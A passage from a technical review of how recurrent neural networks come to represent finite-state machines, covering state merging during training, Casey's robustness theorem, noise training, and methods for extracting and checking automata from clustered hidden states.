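The automaton started small and grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string. This tree was a lookup table and did not determine what would happen at an eleventh symbol. When the training error reached zero, the states began to merge, and eventually every transition led to an existing state. This fixed the network's behaviour for strings of every length, and the error dropped at all tested lengths at the same time.

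Nothing in the training procedure was designed to produce this. The loss covered only the short strings, and the researchers used no noise or weight penalty.

### The condition for merging

The network's output varies continuously with its hidden state. If two strings have nearby hidden states and the same correct answer, but the network is right about only one, moving the misclassified string's hidden state towards the other's also moves its output towards the correct answer. Training can therefore reduce the error by bringing the two states together.

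A one-dimensional version shows when this happens. Let d be the distance between the two hidden states, and let β be the rate at which the output after some continuation changes with distance. The network's answers for the two strings then differ by βd. If the correct answers are the same, this difference is an error, and its contribution to the loss is proportional to (βd)². Gradient descent reduces both factors:

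rate of change of d = −r_h β² d

rate of change of β = −r_β β d²

Here r_h and r_β are the speeds at which the network learns hidden states and outputs. These equations imply that the quantity

d² − (r_h/r_β) β²

stays constant during training. Training stops when βd is zero, which can happen in two ways. If the constant is positive, β goes to zero and the hidden states stay apart, so the network keeps both and learns to ignore the difference. If the constant is negative, d goes to zero and the states merge.

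van Rossem and Saxe derive the same result for many dimensions and for N continuations that occur in the training data after both strings. The hidden states receive an error signal from all N continuations, while each output rate receives one only from its own. The ratio r_h/r_β is therefore N times a constant c, and β² becomes an average over the continuations. With starting values d₀ and β₀, the final squared distance is

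d₀² − N c β₀²

or zero if this number is negative. For example, let d₀² be 0.5, β₀² be 0.1 and c be 1. With two continuations, the states end at a squared distance of 0.3. With ten, they merge.

If the correct answers differ after even one continuation, βd must settle at a nonzero value for that continuation. The distance d then cannot be zero, so the two strings never merge.

The starting values depend on the initial weights. If each update shrinks differences by a factor G below 1, then d₀² is roughly proportional to G^m, where m is the length of the shorter string. Likewise, β₀² is roughly proportional to G^n, where n is the length of the shortest continuation. Two strings with the same future therefore merge if

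C < N · G^(n−m)

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. The shortest continuation in this experiment is the empty one, so n is 0. Merging then requires enough data (a large N), small initial weights (a small G) and strings that are long enough (a large m).

This model does not explain why the tree appears first, because in it the hidden states of two strings with the same future only move closer together. The researchers built a second model in which the two states can move at different speeds. A longer string passes through the same weights more often, so its hidden state should respond faster to training. The two states can therefore move apart before they merge. In the trained network, pairs with a larger difference in length more often separated before merging.

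### How strong the evidence is

In all 103,460 pairs of strings that merged, the two strings had identical future outputs. This result fits the model but does little to confirm it, because no network that has fitted its training data can give strings of different parity the same hidden state. The pairs are also not independent, since 103,285 of them come from a single group of 455 strings.

The predictions about length, data and weights are better tests. As predicted, mergers occurred only among strings above a threshold length. The researchers also varied the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights, and tested each network on 30 strings of 100 symbols. Every network fitted its training data. Networks with too little data or initial weights that were too large kept the tree and scored 50% on the long strings, the same as chance. With enough data and small enough initial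 weights, networks scored 100%, and the boundary between the two outcomes was sharp. A network can therefore fit its training strings perfectly without merging them into the states of the task.

Shrinkage of the whole state space cannot explain the mergers, because the average distance between hidden states never fell during training.

Many strings that could have merged did not. Short strings stayed separate, as the condition predicts, but so did some pairs above the threshold length, perhaps because they never came close enough to affect each other. The final automaton had far more than the two states that parity needs, although merging its equivalent states reduced it to the correct two-state machine. Leftover states like these may be one reason clusterings of trained networks often need several clusters per automaton state.

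van Rossem and Saxe also claim a guarantee. If the training data contain all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton, a finite automaton that fits the data must be right on every string. This works for parity, where the current answer identifies the state, but not in general. The language without three consecutive zeros has a four-state automaton. Take a tree of all strings of up to three symbols, and let each fourth symbol lead back to any state with the right answer. If 1110 leads back to the start, the machine is right on every string of up to four symbols but accepts 111000, because it has lost the first of the three zeros. Larger automata therefore need longer training strings than the claim suggests.

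The researchers repeated their experiments on randomly generated automata with one to seven states and describe the results as consistently similar. They show one example in detail and give no success rate. A tanh network trained on parity also behaved similarly. The initial weight scale was 0.1 in the original experiment, but 0.025 for the random automata and 0.01 for the tanh network, so the boundary for one task or design may not hold for another.

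Their theory covers only pairs of nearby hidden states in a network flexible enough to move each freely. It leaves out interactions among larger groups of states and the effects of architecture, weight penalties and noise. They acknowledge that any of these might matter, and that a finite automaton may be the wrong description for more complex or continuous data.

### Casey's theorem and robustness to noise

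Another argument for learned structure does not depend on how training works. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. The theorem requires the computation to be robust, meaning that the network still gives the right answers when limited noise disturbs its hidden state.

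*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on discrete-time recurrent networks, states the conclusion more exactly. Each automaton state has its own closed region of the network's state space, and these regions do not overlap. Each region has an interior, so it is not just a set of isolated points. From any point in a region, the network gives the same outputs as the automaton from the corresponding state.

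A correct network has to give inequivalent strings different hidden states, but these can be arbitrarily close together. If the network must also stay correct when noise moves the hidden state by up to ε in any direction at each step, the hidden states of inequivalent strings must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, noise could move both states to the point halfway between them, and the network could no longer distinguish the strings.

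But a gap between the hidden states of different classes does not make a network robust to noise. The hand-built parity network classifies every string correctly, and its hidden states for Even and Odd are at least 1 apart. The network uses these states only through the value h1 − 2·h2, which is 1 for Odd and 0 for Even. If noise lowers this value slightly below 1, reading a 0 does not correct it, so errors add up. Noise that lowers the value by 0.01 at each step makes the network wrongly output "even" after a 1 followed by about 50 zeros.

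To prevent this, the update has to undo small errors. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* gives conditions for a network to behave as a finite-state machine. The starting hidden state must lie in the region for the automaton's start state. For every region and symbol, the update must send the whole region into the region for the automaton's next state. The network must also give the correct output everywhere in each region. If these conditions hold, the network is correct on strings of any length, because each step starts and ends in the right region. To tolerate noise smaller than ε, each update must also land at least ε inside the next region.

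The update must therefore pull states within a region together while keeping the regions apart. For parity, this means the update cannot be contractive over the whole space.

Robustness also limits what a network can compute. If its units have bounded values, as tanh units do, only finitely many hidden states more than 2ε apart fit in the state space. The network can then distinguish only finitely many classes of strings, so its language is regular by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Casey's original article included this result as a corollary, but the proof was faulty. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) restated the underlying theorem in a more general form and repaired the proof.

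The limit on the noise matters because networks cannot recognise many regular languages if the noise can reach a large enough part of the state space, as Maass and Sontag showed in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*. Gaussian noise can do this because it occasionally produces very large values. For example, a network that has to remember whether a string began with 0 has a small chance of losing the answer at every step, so it will almost certainly lose it over a long enough string.

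The theorem guarantees less than the clustering hypothesis assumes. It applies only to robust networks, and high accuracy on test strings does not show that a network is robust. Even when it applies, the hidden states within one region can form several clusters or spread out evenly. The regions can also have any shape, so the theorem does not imply that the labels are linearly separable.

### Training with noise

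If robustness requires well-separated regions, adding noise during training should encourage them. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) tested this in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, using Elman networks of 20 tanh units. They added Gaussian noise to every unit's input at each step, before applying the tanh.

Noise in a tanh unit's input has less effect on its output when the output is close to −1 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. When the input is 0, the slope is 1, so noise of 0.1 changes the output by about 0.1. When the input is 3, the slope is about 0.01, so the same noise changes the output by about 0.001.

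The researchers also penalised large weights, which pushes unneeded units towards zero. They multiplied the noise by each unit's previous activation, so that a unit at zero receives no noise and is not driven back towards −1 or 1.

Networks trained on nine regular languages and on adding numbers digit by digit all reached 100% accuracy on the validation data. One of the languages, Tomita 3, forbids an odd run of b's after an odd run of a's. The network trained on it used only four of its 20 units, and the values of those four were close to −1 or 1. Four such units allow 16 combinations, and the hidden states formed tight clusters at eight of them. From each cluster, a given symbol always led to the same next cluster. The eight clusters reduced to the five states of the minimal automaton, so even this very regular network had redundant states.

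Next they tested whether the clusters were stable. They started the network in a cluster, displaced its hidden state at random and fed it more symbols. In 1,000 trials with the Tomita 3 network, the hidden states converged on the expected cluster within a few symbols, even when the displacement put some units outside the range that tanh can produce. They repeated the test from every cluster with every string of five symbols, and the average spread around the cluster centres fell almost to zero.

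A contractive network recovers from a disturbance even if it has not learned the task's states, so testing recovery is not enough. In the untrained one-unit network, for example, a displacement of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0064 after three symbols. The analyst must also start the network in each of two clusters with different futures, feed it the same symbols both times, and check that the hidden states stay apart for as long as the futures differ.

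Very long strings test this second requirement. The training strings had at most 100 symbols, and the test strings had a million. One language contained the strings that start with b and end with a, so the network had to remember the first symbol. The networks trained with noise made no errors at any position. A standard LSTM began to fail on Tomita 3 after about 300,000 symbols, and much earlier on the other language. The LSTM differs in design as well as in training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

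These results show that noise can produce stable clusters, but not how often ordinary training does. In one of the researchers' plots, a typical unit trained without noise took values across the whole range from −1 to 1, which suggests that the two kinds of training differ. Ginn and colleagues use a penalty with a similar purpose when building their transducers. It limits how far the weights can stretch a vector. They expected this to encourage stable fixed points, and they found that it made extraction more reliable. However, too strong a penalty would make the whole update contractive, and the clusters would then reflect only recent symbols.

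### Discrete outputs without stable states

A network can also behave as if it switched between a few states even when it has no stable states. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate random processes called hidden Markov models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. A hidden Markov model has a few states, moves between them at random, and at each step emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state. The simplest model they used has two states. It stays in its current state with probability 0.95, and each state emits its own characteristic symbol 99% of the time.

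Each network had 150 ReLU units. At each step, its only input was 100 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and it output one of three symbols. It was trained to generate sequences with the same statistics as the model's.

Without input, every hidden state the researchers tried in such a network moved to the same fixed point. One might have expected a separate stable hidden state for each state of the model, with noise occasionally moving the network from one to another. With noisy input, the hidden state instead went round a closed orbit in one direction. It lingered in slow regions, each associated with a different output, and crossed quickly between them. Larger noise made the orbit wider.

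In the network that imitated the two-state model, two groups of three units start the crossings between slow regions. In a slow region, the inputs to one group are far below zero, so its ReLU units are off. Near the edge, the inputs approach zero, and a little noise can switch the units on and send the hidden state into the next region. Silencing these units kept the network in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Much larger groups accumulate the noise that triggers the switch, and removing their noise also stopped the crossings.

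Torre and colleagues define the slow regions, which they call "clusters", by how long the output stays the same, not by distances between hidden states. A clustering algorithm would probably find them too. The two-state model stays in each state for 20 steps on average. If the network does the same and a crossing takes two steps, about 91% of its hidden states lie in the slow regions. K-means with two clusters would then probably put one centre in each region and give a high silhouette score. DBSCAN might join the two regions through the states on the crossings, depending on its radius.

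None of these results would show that the regions depend on noise. To find this out, the analyst would have to run the network without input and see the states in both regions converge to the single fixed point. Clustering also ignores the order of the hidden states, so it would not show the direction of the orbit.

The cluster count would also be misleading. Other networks imitated chains of three, four and five states in which the symbol probabilities change gradually from one end to the other. Networks that imitated the longer chains did not develop more slow regions, but produced the finer gradation by changing how the readout was aligned with the orbit. In the five-state chain, each middle state lasts only 1.06 steps on average, which is too brief for the network to linger in a separate region for that state. When the imitated model had three states that could all reach each other, or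 four in a ring, the networks formed several orbits that joined different pairs of slow regions.

The analyst also could not check the clusters against the hidden Markov model's states by computing ambiguity. The network generates its own sequence from random numbers, so none of those states is the correct label for a given hidden state of the network. The most likely output could serve as a label, but the linear readout automatically separates hidden states by that label.

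The most useful way to check whether a network works as an automaton is to restart it several times from the same hidden state with different noise. In an automaton, the current cluster and the next symbol determine the next cluster, and small amounts of noise make no difference. When Torre and colleagues restarted their networks from a slow region with fresh noise, some runs crossed to another region and others stayed. Runs that started in the middle of a crossing remained close together.

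These networks are consistent with Casey's theorem, which concerns tasks where noise must not change the answer. Here the noise is the input, and the network cannot switch without it. The study covers only small models with symmetric transitions and at most three output symbols, and the researchers analysed only training runs that had converged.

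## Extracting a finite-state machine from clusters and checking it

Clusters of hidden states can serve as the states of a finite automaton. The analyst adds transitions by recording how the network moves between clusters as it reads symbols. The resulting machine is often small enough to read and test. Because clustering algorithms return clusters for almost any data, an analyst can extract a machine from almost any network, but checking whether the machine behaves like the network is harder.

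### From clusters to an automaton

The basic method has five steps:

1. Cluster the hidden states from a sample of strings. The cluster that contains the network's starting state becomes the start state.
2. For each cluster and symbol, record which clusters the network moves to.
3. If the same symbol leads from one cluster to several others, keep the most common destination or split the cluster.
4. Mark a cluster as accepting if the network accepts at most of its hidden states.
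5. Merge equivalent clusters.

Suppose a parity network has four clusters, one for each combination of parity and last symbol, and its starting state lies in Even-0. The first four steps give this automaton:

| Cluster | On 0 | On 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-0 | Even-0 | Odd-1 | no |
| Even-1 | Even-0 | Odd-1 | no |
| Odd-0 | Odd-0 | Even-1 | yes |
| Odd-1 | Odd-0 | Even-1 | yes |

To merge equivalent clusters, the analyst first puts the rejecting clusters in one group and the accepting clusters in another. The analyst then splits any group in which two clusters lead to different groups on the same symbol, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. Here all four clusters stay in their group on 0 and move to the other group on 1, so neither group splits. The two groups are the states Even and Odd of the minimal automaton.

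Extra clusters do little harm, because merging equivalent clusters never changes the automaton's output. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth extracted machines with two to seven states and found k-means more reliable with a large k, such as 20. Having too few clusters is more serious, because merging cannot separate states that the clustering has combined.

Researchers record transitions in different ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, counted every transition in the sample and kept the most frequent one for each cluster and symbol. Zeng and colleagues instead set the hidden state to each cluster's centre, ran the network for one symbol, and found the centre nearest to the resulting state. Omlin and Giles also used a single hidden state from each region. Testing one state per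 cluster is quick, but it misses any other states in the cluster that lead to a different cluster.

The sample must also cover every transition the machine will need, so Ginn and colleagues added artificial strings to their training data. Without them, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on their inflection and pronunciation data.

### Conflicting transitions

Clusters can match the network's answers perfectly and still give a useless automaton. For the language without three consecutive zeros, suppose the hidden states form three clusters: No-zeros, for accepted strings that end in no zeros, Some-zeros, the earlier superstate for one or two final zeros, and Rejecting. Each cluster is pure with respect to the answer. Running all 1,024 strings of length ten gives these transitions out of Some-zeros:

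| Next symbol | To No-zeros | To Some-zeros | To Rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,121 | 520 |
| 1 | 1,641 | 0 | 0 |

The majority rule keeps the 1,121 transitions and discards the 520. This leaves no path from the start to Rejecting, so the automaton accepts every string, including the 520 that the network rejects. Merging then reduces the automaton to a single state.

The analyst can fix this by splitting the cluster, separating the hidden states that lead to Rejecting from those that do not. This divides Some-zeros into strings with one final zero and strings with two. The transitions are then consistent, and the automaton is correct. After each split, the analyst has to recheck the clusters that lead into the divided one, because their transitions may now conflict.

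An automaton gives the same answer as the network on every string if its clusters meet two conditions for all hidden states that the network can reach:

- The network gives the same answer at every state in a cluster.
- For each symbol, every state in a cluster leads to the same next cluster.

The proof goes through the string one symbol at a time. At the start, the hidden state lies in the automaton's current cluster. If it does so before a symbol is read, the second condition guarantees that it still does afterwards. The first condition then guarantees that the network and the automaton give the same answer.

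Clusters can also be pure in a stronger sense, where all the hidden states in a cluster correspond to the same state of the minimal automaton. If a symbol leads from such a cluster to several others, those clusters all correspond to the same state, so the analyst can keep any of these transitions. If the sample covers every transition and the accepting states are marked correctly, the extracted automaton recognises the true language. It may still not describe the network, because longer strings can lead to hidden states in the wrong cluster, and the network then makes mistakes that the automaton does not.

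### How errors build up

The analyst can measure consistency on new strings as the share of steps at which the automaton's transition leads to the network's actual next cluster. (Transitional accuracy, described earlier, does the same for a probe.) A high share per step can still mean poor agreement over a whole string. If the share is 99% and errors are independent, the automaton follows the network for 100 steps with probability

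0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

With 99.9% per step, the probability is about 0.90.

The effect of transition errors on the final answer depends on the language. In parity, a wrong transition leads to the opposite state, and the automaton stays wrong until a second error cancels the first. With independent errors at 1% of steps, the final answer after 100 steps is right with probability (1 + 0.98^100)/2, or about 57%. In the language of strings that end in 1, the next symbol corrects any error, so the answer is right 99% of the time at any length.

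Errors are often not independent. In the Some-zeros example, they all occur at the one step that every rejected string contains. An analyst therefore has to compare whole strings, including long ones.

The usual measure of an extracted automaton is fidelity, the share of strings on which it and the network give the same output. Papers do not always define fidelity carefully. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports a fidelity of 100 for networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages, but its formula adds up disagreements, so perfect agreement would give 0. The reported values are presumably percentages of agreement.

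Fidelity also depends on the choice of strings. If a network rejects nearly all random strings, an automaton that rejects everything has high fidelity on them. Reporting fidelity separately for the strings the network accepts and those it rejects would expose this.

Testing a finite set of strings cannot prove that the extracted machine and the network agree on all strings, and in general no algorithm can decide whether they do. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can determine, for every ReLU network that assigns a weight to each string and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two assign the same weights. The proof relies on exact arithmetic, which lets a hidden unit store unlimited information.

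### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that an extracted machine may be a product of the extraction method. He started from the definition of a state in automata theory, which depends only on future outputs. Clustering instead groups hidden states by their current positions, which may not reflect their future outputs.

His first argument concerns systems in which small differences grow. In one of his examples, a number between 0 and 1 is doubled at each step and only its fractional part is kept. An observer writes A if the number is in the lowest third of the range, B if it is in the middle third and C if it is in the highest. Whether the number starts at 0.100 or 0.101, the observer's first eight letters are A, A, B, C, B, A, B, C. The next letter is B for the first number, which has become 0.600, and C for the second, which has become 0.856.

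The system is deterministic, but in the observer's record it seems to go to B or C at random. Using smaller cells does not remove this apparent randomness, because each step stretches a cell to twice its width. If all cells have the same width, some points in a cell always land in a different cell from the others.

Recurrent networks can behave this way too. Kolen ran a network of three tanh units from 1,000 starting states within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the states lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region that the network visits.

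His second argument is that the choice of cells can determine what kind of machine the observer finds. In his example, a point moves round a circle at constant speed, and the observer regularly records l when it is on the left and r when it is on the right. A run of r's followed by a run of l's counts as a sentence, and the numbers of r's and l's in each sentence differ by at most one. If the observer pools sentences from points moving at many different speeds, no finite automaton can recognise the resulting language, but a context-free grammar can describe it. Dividing the circle into three regions gives a language that is not even context-free. Kolen concluded that "the researcher's bias" determines whether a system is equivalent to a finite automaton.

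The second argument is less relevant to a single network, because the complexity comes from pooling points with different speeds. With two regions, there are at most three different sentences at any one speed, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite set of sentences.

The first argument is stronger, but it applies only if small differences inside a cluster grow. Kolen showed that this can happen in a recurrent network, but did not show that training on a regular language causes it. The differences cannot grow enough to separate states into different clusters if the network sends each whole region into the next one, as in the conditions for a robust automaton in the previous section. Perturbing the hidden state and running the network further tests which case applies.

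Kolen also accepted one use of extraction, in which an engineer trains a network only to obtain a finite-state machine and then discards the network. In that case, it does not matter whether the machine describes the network's dynamics.

### Clusters that disappear on long strings

Zeng and colleagues trained second-order networks with four or five hidden units on 100 to 300 strings. The tasks were four Tomita languages and a vending machine that accepts once the coins add up to more than 30 cents. The hidden states formed clusters during training, and applying k-means to them gave automata equivalent to the minimal ones.

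In *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) report that the clusters began to merge on longer strings and eventually became indistinguishable. This happened in 14 of 15 trained networks. In one example, the training strings had at most 15 symbols, and the states merged when the network was tested on strings of up to 50. The paper describes the network as gradually losing track of where its states are.

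This is almost the reverse of Kolen's first example, where differences inside a cell grow. Here the differences between clusters shrink. In both cases, an automaton extracted from short strings no longer describes the network on long ones.

Not all networks have this problem. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks with two recurrent layers, trained only on short strings, often correctly classified all test strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The networks from the previous section that were trained with noise remained stable for much longer.

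Zeng and colleagues responded by making the hidden state discrete. They first tried rounding the hidden values of a trained network, but the network's accuracy on its training strings fell from 100% to 85%. They then used rounding during training as well. Each unit outputs 0.8 if its value is at least 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. Rounding has no useful slope for gradient descent, so the training rule uses the slope of the sigmoid instead.

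A network of this kind with n units has at most 2^n hidden states, so it is a finite automaton and needs no clustering. For the language without three consecutive zeros, the researchers found six hidden states, which reduced to the four states of the minimal automaton. These networks needed about 30% more passes through the data to train than ordinary networks. In a related approach, Das and Mozer clustered the hidden states during training, assuming that each was a noisy copy of one of a finite set of true states.

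Kolen accepted that discretisation removes the apparent randomness, but he compared a discretised network to a digital circuit, whose states cluster because an engineer built it that way. The machine extracted from such a network is exact, but it is not evidence that ordinary networks organise their hidden states in the same way.

### Refining the clusters with queries

One response that leaves the network unchanged is to split regions whenever its outputs show that they are too coarse. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did this in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) with the L* algorithm (Angluin, 1987). L* learns an automaton through two kinds of query, which check whether a given string is in the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the second kind of query must return a counterexample, a string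 that the automaton misclassifies.

The network can answer the first kind of question directly. To answer the second, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with another machine, whose states are regions of the hidden-state space. At first, the whole space is one region. Suppose two strings w and v lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so some continuation z distinguishes those two states. The researchers then run the network on wz and vz:

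- If the automaton is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises the automaton.
- If the automaton is right about both, the network gives them different answers. The region has combined hidden states with different futures, so a classifier splits it.

This comes close to Kolen's definition of a state, because future outputs determine what gets separated. Distance affects only where the classifier draws the new boundary. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, so every state in the final automaton reflects something the network does. However, the procedure can stop too early, because the two machines may agree with each other while both still differ from the network. In one of 54 experiments on random languages, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

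Results on regular languages were otherwise good. In 36 of the 54 experiments, the extracted automaton recognised exactly the language used for training. For GRUs trained on random ten-state automata with three symbols, the extracted automata's average agreement with the network was at least 99.8% at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. Most of the automata extracted from these GRUs had 10 or 11 states, although one had 155.

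Dividing every hidden unit's range in half, as Omlin and Giles had proposed, worked much worse on the same networks. It did not produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, and they covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

The researchers also trained a GRU to recognise balanced brackets with letters between them. No finite automaton can do this at every depth of nesting, and each automaton L* proposed was correct only up to some depth. Counterexamples raised that depth one level at a time. After 400 seconds, the automaton handled eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. When the researchers searched for counterexamples with random strings instead, the automaton handled two levels and agreed with the network on 87.12% of the training strings. The automata extracted using k-means with up to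 100 clusters came close to handling three levels, but they also accepted some unbalanced strings.

The query method can also find errors that ordinary testing misses. An LSTM trained on simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the query method found short strings that the network accepted although they contained no @ sign. Neither the query method nor k-means extraction gave a usable description of this network. The k-means automaton rejected every string, and the last automaton from the query method had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings.

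Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, use the same overall approach with flat boundaries between regions, which take less computation than the curved boundaries Weiss and colleagues use. They also test whether starting from k-means clusters reduces the number of splits.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

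Refinement starts with one region and splits it. The opposite approach starts with a separate state for every string and merges them. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, first build a tree with one state for each prefix in a sample, marked according to the network's answer. This tree agrees with the network on the sample but accepts no other strings. They then merge two states if

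- the network gives the same answer at both, and
- the cosine of the angle between their hidden states is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number such as 0.01.

Merging creates loops, so the automaton can classify strings outside the sample. The final step is ordinary minimisation. κ has to be set in advance, unlike the number of states. In one example, κ = 0.5 merged too much and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the automaton had many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to the correct two.

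Van Rossem and Saxe in principle merge states only if their hidden vectors are identical, which rules out conflicting transitions. Merrill and Tsilivis merge states whose vectors are similar, so conflicts can arise. They acknowledge that the resulting automaton may be nondeterministic, in which case it needs to be converted to a deterministic one.

They justify the cosine test for tanh networks whose units are all close to −1 or 1. With 100 units, two different combinations of −1 and 1 have a cosine of at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 never merges them. Their result guarantees that hidden states near different combinations also stay separate if each state is within about 0.029 of its nearest combination when both are scaled to length 1. The test works less well for other networks because the cosine ignores magnitude. For example, it would merge all the hidden states of the one-unit network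 from earlier sections if they had the same answer.

The researchers trained 100-unit Elman networks on the seven Tomita languages until they classified every test string correctly. They extracted automata from 300 strings of length ten and tested them on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. State merging and k-means with k = 20 both found the correct automaton for the first six languages. For the seventh, whose strings have the form b…ba…ab…ba…a, where any run may be empty, state merging averaged 99.62% accuracy and found the correct automaton in three of five runs. K-means averaged 57.35%, and its smallest automaton had one state. A majority vote over conflicting transitions can cause this, as in the Some-zeros example, but the paper does not identify the cause.

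Longer training made extraction easier even when it no longer improved task accuracy. On Tomita 6, a network had perfect accuracy after both 2 and 20 passes through the data, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20. For the first six languages, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall with further training, though it sometimes rose suddenly. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that training itself merges redundant states, which is consistent with what van Rossem and Saxe observed in their parity network.

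### A correct automaton from a network that makes mistakes

Wang and colleagues found that an extracted automaton can be far more accurate than its network. They trained second-order networks on Tomita languages with strings of 3 to 15 symbols, extracted automata with k-means, and tested on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols:

| Language | Passes through the data | Network, short strings | Network, 200 symbols | Automaton, 200 symbols |
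|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 70 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| No three consecutive zeros | 30 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| No three consecutive zeros | 40 | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Even numbers of zeros and ones | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| Even numbers of zeros and ones | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The paper's heading calls these values errors, but its text treats them as accuracies.)

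After 40 passes on the language without three consecutive zeros, the automaton classified all the long strings correctly and the network only 1.0% of them. They therefore agreed on only 1.0%, so the automaton had almost no fidelity to the network at this length. The clusters probably came from short strings, on which the network's hidden states were still separated. The automaton applied the transitions between these clusters exactly at every length, while the network's hidden states drifted.

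Suppose an automaton is right on a share a of the strings and the network on a share t. If there are only two possible answers, fidelity is between |a + t − 1| and 1 − |a − t|. For example, if both are right 90% of the time, fidelity can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If one of them is always right, fidelity equals the other's accuracy.

Beating the network on long strings does not prove that an automaton is correct either. Only about one in 17 million random strings of 200 symbols avoids three consecutive zeros. Wang and colleagues kept the natural proportions of accepted and rejected strings, so an automaton that rejected everything would also score practically 100%. In their experiments, two networks with nine hidden units were right on all short test strings, while the automata extracted from them were right on only 93% and 98%. On longer strings, the automata made fewer errors than the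 networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the incorrect automata still reject many of the strings that correct ones would, and that such strings dominate the longer test sets.

Some differences from the true language came from the training data. The automata for three of the languages had one or two more states than the minimal ones because they rejected valid strings of fewer than three symbols, and the training data contained no strings that short.

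Wang and colleagues also present their work as a reply to Kolen. They trained ten networks per language from different random starting states and extracted an automaton from each with every k from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of the extractions gave a fully accurate automaton, ranging from 50% for Tomita 3 to 100% for Tomita 1, and many failures came from small values of k. So extraction often works whatever starting state is chosen before training. But Kolen's argument concerned two nearby hidden states in the same trained network, and they did not test whether such states move apart.

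### Transducers for real words

Most of these experiments used artificial languages. Ginn and colleagues applied extraction to real words, using finite-state transducers, which are automata that also write output at each transition. To inflect a verb, for example, a transducer reads the verb with its grammatical tags and writes the correct form.

Their method clusters the hidden states of an Elman network with k-means and resolves conflicts in two ways. If a symbol leads from a cluster to several destinations, and at least two of them occur more often than a set threshold, a classifier splits the cluster. Otherwise the method keeps the most common transition. They compared the results with OSTIA, a standard algorithm that learns transducers by merging the states of a prefix tree without a neural network, and with a variant called DD-OSTIA. These are the averages of the accuracies in the paper,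 each for completely correct outputs on new words:

| Task | Data sets | Extracted | OSTIA | DD-OSTIA | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22 | 76% | 16% | 17% | 90% |
| Pronunciation | 15 | 33% | 6% | 9% | – |
| Historical spelling | 7 | 51% | 44% | 43% | – |

(Some runs of the two comparison algorithms reached a time limit of one day before they finished.)

The extracted transducers beat both algorithms on 21 of the 22 inflection data sets, all 15 for pronunciation and 4 of the 7 for historical spelling. For nine of the inflection data sets, they were within 5 percentage points of the experts' transducers, which took about 40 hours each to write.

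Pronunciation was harder partly because it depends on later letters. The "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "cent" sound different, but a network that reads from left to right has to output a sound before it reads the next letter. This problem comes from the task and how it aligns letters with sounds, so better clusters would not fix it.

The scores measure agreement with the correct outputs, not fidelity to the network. When a transducer is wrong, the network may have made the same mistake, or the extraction may have introduced it. Scoring the network and the transducer on the same words and counting how often they agree would separate these cases.

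The extracted transducers also tend to be much larger than the experts'. For Cebuano, both were right on 86.5% of the test words, but the extracted transducer had 280 states after minimisation and the expert's had 30. The minimisation treats each pair of input and output as a single symbol, so it keeps two states separate if they write the same letters at different steps. Some of the extra states may exist only for this reason.

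## Testing whether the network uses what was found

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on anything the network does later. Probing and clustering cannot reveal this, because they describe hidden states without changing them. To find out whether a network uses a property, the analyst has to change part of a hidden state while the network runs and check whether its later outputs change as predicted.

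### Information that is present but unused

The two-unit parity network from the first section has two Even states, (0, 0) and (2, 1). Even strings lead to (0, 0) if they end in 0 and to (2, 1) if they end in 1, so a probe can identify the last symbol of an Even string with 100% accuracy. This information has no effect on later answers, because the network uses only h1 − 2·h2, which is 0 in both states.

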